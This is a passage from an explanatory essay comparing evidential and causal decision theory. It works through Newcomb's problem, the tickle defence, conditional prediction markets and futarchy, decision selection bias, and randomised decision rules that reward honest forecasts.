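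The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a proof by Nielsen (2024) that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. For example, suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box for free, and the predictor has taken this into account. After looking, even an evidentialist would take both boxes, since the choice would no longer indicate anything about the contents. The box is therefore empty 99% of the time when the agent looks, and an evidentialist would pay up to $979,000 not to look. It seems strange to pay to avoid free information about a box whose contents are already settled, although agents who refuse to look do end up with more money.

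Evidential theory has its own advantages. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, points out that philosophers understand probabilistic independence much better than causal independence. Jeffrey's formula also gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possibilities, while the causal formula depends on choosing the right K. Suppose a careless causalist used "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the two states, with fixed probabilities of 99% and 1%. The values would be $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, just as on the evidential calculation. Lewis ruled this out by allowing only states that the act can't affect, and whether the predictor is right depends on the act. An agent needs causal knowledge to apply that rule, just as an analyst does to choose which variables to adjust for.

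### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that evidentialists don't need causal concepts to get the smoking case right. A gene can't move someone's hand towards a cigarette directly. It has to work through something like a craving, and the agent can feel a craving (the "tickle") before deciding. Suppose the 1,000 people divide like this:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
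|---|---|---|
| Feel a craving | 375, of whom 300 carry the gene | 125, of whom 100 carry the gene |
| Feel no craving | 125, of whom 25 carry the gene | 375, of whom 75 carry the gene |

The totals are the same as before, but 80% of people with a craving carry the gene and 20% of people without one do, whether or not they smoke. An agent that notices a craving therefore learns nothing more about whether it has the gene by choosing to smoke. Its chance of cancer is 42% either way, so smoking is worth 5 − 42 = −37 and abstaining is worth −42. If it feels no craving, the values are −13 and −18. Both theories now favour smoking. *Evidential Decision Theory* says that the craving, or tickle, "screens off" smoking from cancer.

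Eells's general argument assumes that a rational agent knows its beliefs and desires and bases its choices on them. Any common cause of the choice and the outcome must then influence the choice through beliefs and desires that the agent has already taken into account, so the choice adds no evidence about that cause. Eells also applied this argument to Newcomb's problem and concluded that an evidentialist should take both boxes.

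Ahmed discusses the tickle defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), but unlike Eells, he doesn't want it to produce the causalist answer in every case. He defends evidential theory as a rival to causal theory and accepts one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so he only needs the defence to show that examples like the smoking gene aren't counterexamples to evidential theory.

The same reasoning shows that evidential theory does not justify ranking operations by the raw success rates in the kidney-stone study. P in Jeffrey's formula represents the agent's beliefs about its own case, and a hospital that chose operations by those rates would know that its choice did not indicate that a patient's stones were small.

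### Where self-knowledge runs out

Lewis and others objected that some agents don't know their own desires, or don't act on them, and that a decision theory should cover those agents as well. Partial self-knowledge may not be enough. Suppose people in the smoking example judge correctly whether they have a craving only 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to anything else. Among those who think they have one, the cancer rate is 40% for smokers and 32% for non-smokers. The gap of 8 points still outweighs the pleasure of smoking, so the evidential ranking still favours abstaining. (Adjusting for the blurry X-ray left some of the confounding in place for the same reason.)

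The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that an agent might know its desires perfectly but not how they turn into a choice. If the gene weakened people's resolve instead of giving them cravings, smoking would still be evidence of the gene among people who felt the same craving. Eells replied with a more elaborate version of his argument, in which the agent keeps updating its beliefs as it deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that even this version doesn't make the theories agree in every case, and that when evidentialists reach the right answer, they do so for the wrong reason.

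Too much self-knowledge also causes problems. An agent that knows it will smoke gives abstaining a probability of zero, so P(cancer | abstain) is undefined. This is the overlap problem within one agent's beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and held that agents can't assign probabilities to their own acts while they deliberate, which would undermine evidential theory entirely. James Joyce, who defends a causal theory, thinks agents can assign these probabilities.

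In Newcomb's problem, the defence requires almost impossibly accurate self-knowledge. Suppose the predictor worked by detecting a leaning towards one box, and the agent can feel that leaning too. If the box is then 99% likely to be full whichever choice the agent makes, one box is worth $990,000 and two are worth $991,000, so both theories favour two. But the difference is only $1,000, so the evidential ranking favours one box again if the probability of a full box is still more than 0.1 percentage points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Huttegger's recent work on reconciling the theories has a similar limit, since they may still disagree when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

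The tickle defence is a good answer to the smoking case, where the hidden cause plausibly works through something the agent can notice, as the casino gamblers could notice their inclinations. It is a much weaker answer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor in the story can probably tell more about the agent's choice than the agent could learn by introspection.

### Betting on each option

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price reflects how likely they think it is. A conditional market works the same way, but refunds every trade if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that such markets could advise decision-makers. A board could run one market on the company's share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't, then compare the two prices. Hanson calls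 a government run on this principle futarchy. It would use markets to select the policies expected to achieve goals chosen by voters.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, objected that these prices estimate conditional probabilities, which are the wrong quantity for anyone who follows causal decision theory. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), developed the objection with a story about a company whose new owner may hate the chief executive enough to ruin the company out of spite. Some invented numbers show how this distorts the prices:

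| | Probability | Share price if fired | Share price if kept | Chance of firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner has a grudge | 20% | $65 | $60 | 80% |
| Owner has no grudge | 80% | $105 | $100 | 5% |

The chief executive is mediocre, so firing adds $5 in either case. If the owner does fire the chief executive, however, the probability of a grudge rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 80%. If not, it falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76) = 5%. Well-informed traders would therefore set these prices:

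- If fired: 0.8 × $65 + 0.2 × $105 = $73
- If kept: 0.05 × $60 + 0.95 × $100 = $98

If the probability of a grudge is held at 20%, the expected share price is $97 after a firing and $92 without one. Firing therefore raises the expected price by $5, although the market prices make it look $25 worse. The traders haven't made a mistake, since $73 is the right amount to pay for a share in a company whose owner has just fired the chief executive.

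Betting on a later share price, conditional on a firing next week, would rule out a falling price as the cause of the firing, but the grudge could still have caused both because it came before them.

Dynomight's real example came from a play-money market in 2022. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to escalation. They may also have thought that leaders willing to declare one would be willing to take other risks. Dynomight considered the first, causal explanation probably right, but either explanation would fit the prices.

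### Letting the market decide

If the owner promised to follow the market, a hidden grudge could no longer influence the decision. Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that the prices can still go wrong, because traders expect new information to reach the market before the decision. Suppose there are two coins, each with its own contract, and the coin with the higher-priced contract will be flipped. That contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and holders of the other contract get a refund.

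- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.

If everyone will learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is worth almost $1 today. If B always lands heads, the contract pays. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be flipped instead, and the buyer will get a refund. So traders will pay more for B, even though A is slightly more likely to land heads. When a user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market, the price of B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

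The early prices were misleading, but the decision wasn't. By the time the market closed, traders knew what B was, and the higher price belonged to the better coin. Dynomight accepts this and offers a harder version, where each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the market decides immediately and an equal chance that someone reveals the nature of B. The decision is then equally likely to come before or after the news. If B is ahead until the news arrives, the market flips B in half of all cases without knowing what it is, and in another 0.5 × 0.59 after learning that it always lands heads. The fair price of B is

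0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = $0.74

B would therefore stay ahead of A until the news came, even if A landed heads 70% of the time. Half the time, the market would choose a coin 11 points worse than the alternative.

One reader agreed with Dynomight that traders will overpay for an option that is unlikely to win, since they expect a refund, but argued that they will stop once the option is about to win. This is true if everyone knows when the decision will come, but in the harder version nobody does, and the overpriced coin can win.

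Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), agrees that both coin markets produce biased prices, but he thinks people can avoid this problem, which he calls decision selection bias. He had already listed it as a potential problem in the slides for his 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*. The bias arises only if someone decides using information that appeared after traders set the price. Hanson proposes announcing the time of the decision just before making it, and letting people with inside information trade. If the time is uncertain, he would run a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

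In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson tried many relationships between a company's value with and without its chief executive, and found that the bias rarely reversed the ranking. Those cases were artificial, so they don't show how often a reversal would happen in real companies. His remedies also depend on who holds the information. An owner who planned to ruin the company would have a strong reason to keep the plan secret, although an employee who knew of it could profit by trading on it.

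### Why honest forecasts need a lottery

Refunds create another problem, because a forecaster can profit by changing the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. Experts earn money for improving the forecast of whichever option the company chooses.

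If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the forecast for solar. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proves that a payment rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The condition is necessary because, if the company will never choose solar, two experts who disagree only about solar expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them prefer the truth. Dynomight's 2025 post contains a closely related theorem for markets that cancel bets below a certain price.

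To show that a lottery is enough, Chen and colleagues divide each payment by the probability of the option chosen. If the company takes option a with probability d, the expert's expected payment for the forecast about a is

d × (score / d) = score

The probability cancels, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision. (Inverse-propensity weighting uses the same cancellation to correct logged data.) In the energy example, suppose the company takes the leading option 95% of the time and the other option 5%. An honest expert now expects to earn 2/9, or about 0.22. An expert who lies about wind still earns 0.22 for the solar forecast but loses 0.32 for the false wind forecast, whatever the company does.

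The scaling matters as much as the lottery. Suppose that, after everyone had learned what B was, the coin market flipped the leading coin 95% of the time and the other coin 5% of the time. With ordinary refunds, a contract on B would still be worth about 96 cents before they learned this, because an always-tails coin would rarely be flipped. If bets on an unlikely flip were 20 times as large, as the formula requires, the fair price would be 59 cents.

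Dynomight's 2022 post describes another way to use a lottery. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, all bets are cancelled and the decision-maker does whatever seems best, using the market prices as a guide. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss makes the decision. Traders therefore have to price each option as if a coin toss had chosen it. In the company example, they would pay $97 for a share after a firing and $92 otherwise, so the prices would rank the two options correctly.

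These methods have drawbacks. With two options, Dynomight's die leads to the worse one in 1 decision out of 40, which may be tolerable for a company's decisions but not for a decision about a no-fly zone. Making the lottery rarer increases the largest possible payments, because an option with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen needs payments multiplied by 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists high variance and large worst-case losses among the drawbacks. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters don't have to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option could be chosen.

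In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less harmful lottery that would randomly reject 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have adopted. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He accepts that the prices conditional on adoption could still be biased. A reader asked whether the prices conditional on rejection would have to be conditional on a random rejection. It seems that they would, unless nearly all rejections were random.

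The guarantee also covers only experts who care solely about their expected payment for the current forecast, so someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead others and profit by correcting them later. In addition, the probability of choosing each option must depend only on the market's forecasts. The owner in the company example might have fired or kept the chief executive with or without a grudge, but the prices were still wrong because the grudge changed the odds. A decision-maker who only wants to know which option is best can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that paying the expert in the right way, for instance with a share of the profits, can make it most profitable to name the best option.

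### What the choice adds to the ranking

In the smoking, Newcomb and company examples, the gap between two options in a conditional ranking has two parts:

conditional gap = causal gap + difference in what the choices indicate

| Comparison | Conditional gap | Causal gap | What the choices indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking rather than abstaining | −7 | +5 | −12 |
| One box rather than two | +$979,000 | −$1,000 | +$980,000 |
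| Firing rather than keeping | −$25 | +$5 | −$30 |

The last column is zero if P(K | A, x) = P(K | x) for every option A, where x is everything else in the condition. This holds when x includes everything that influences the choice, except influences unrelated to the outcome, such as a coin toss. The ranking can also stay the same when the last column isn't zero, as long as its values are too small to outweigh the causal difference between the options.

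A smoker can meet this requirement by noticing a craving, and a market can meet it by putting prices on decisions made by lottery. The agent in Newcomb's problem would need to know everything the predictor's forecast was based on. Evidentialists and causalists would both take two boxes if they knew this. Otherwise, they disagree about whether the remaining $980,000 is a reason to choose one box or just a fact about the kind of people who choose one box.
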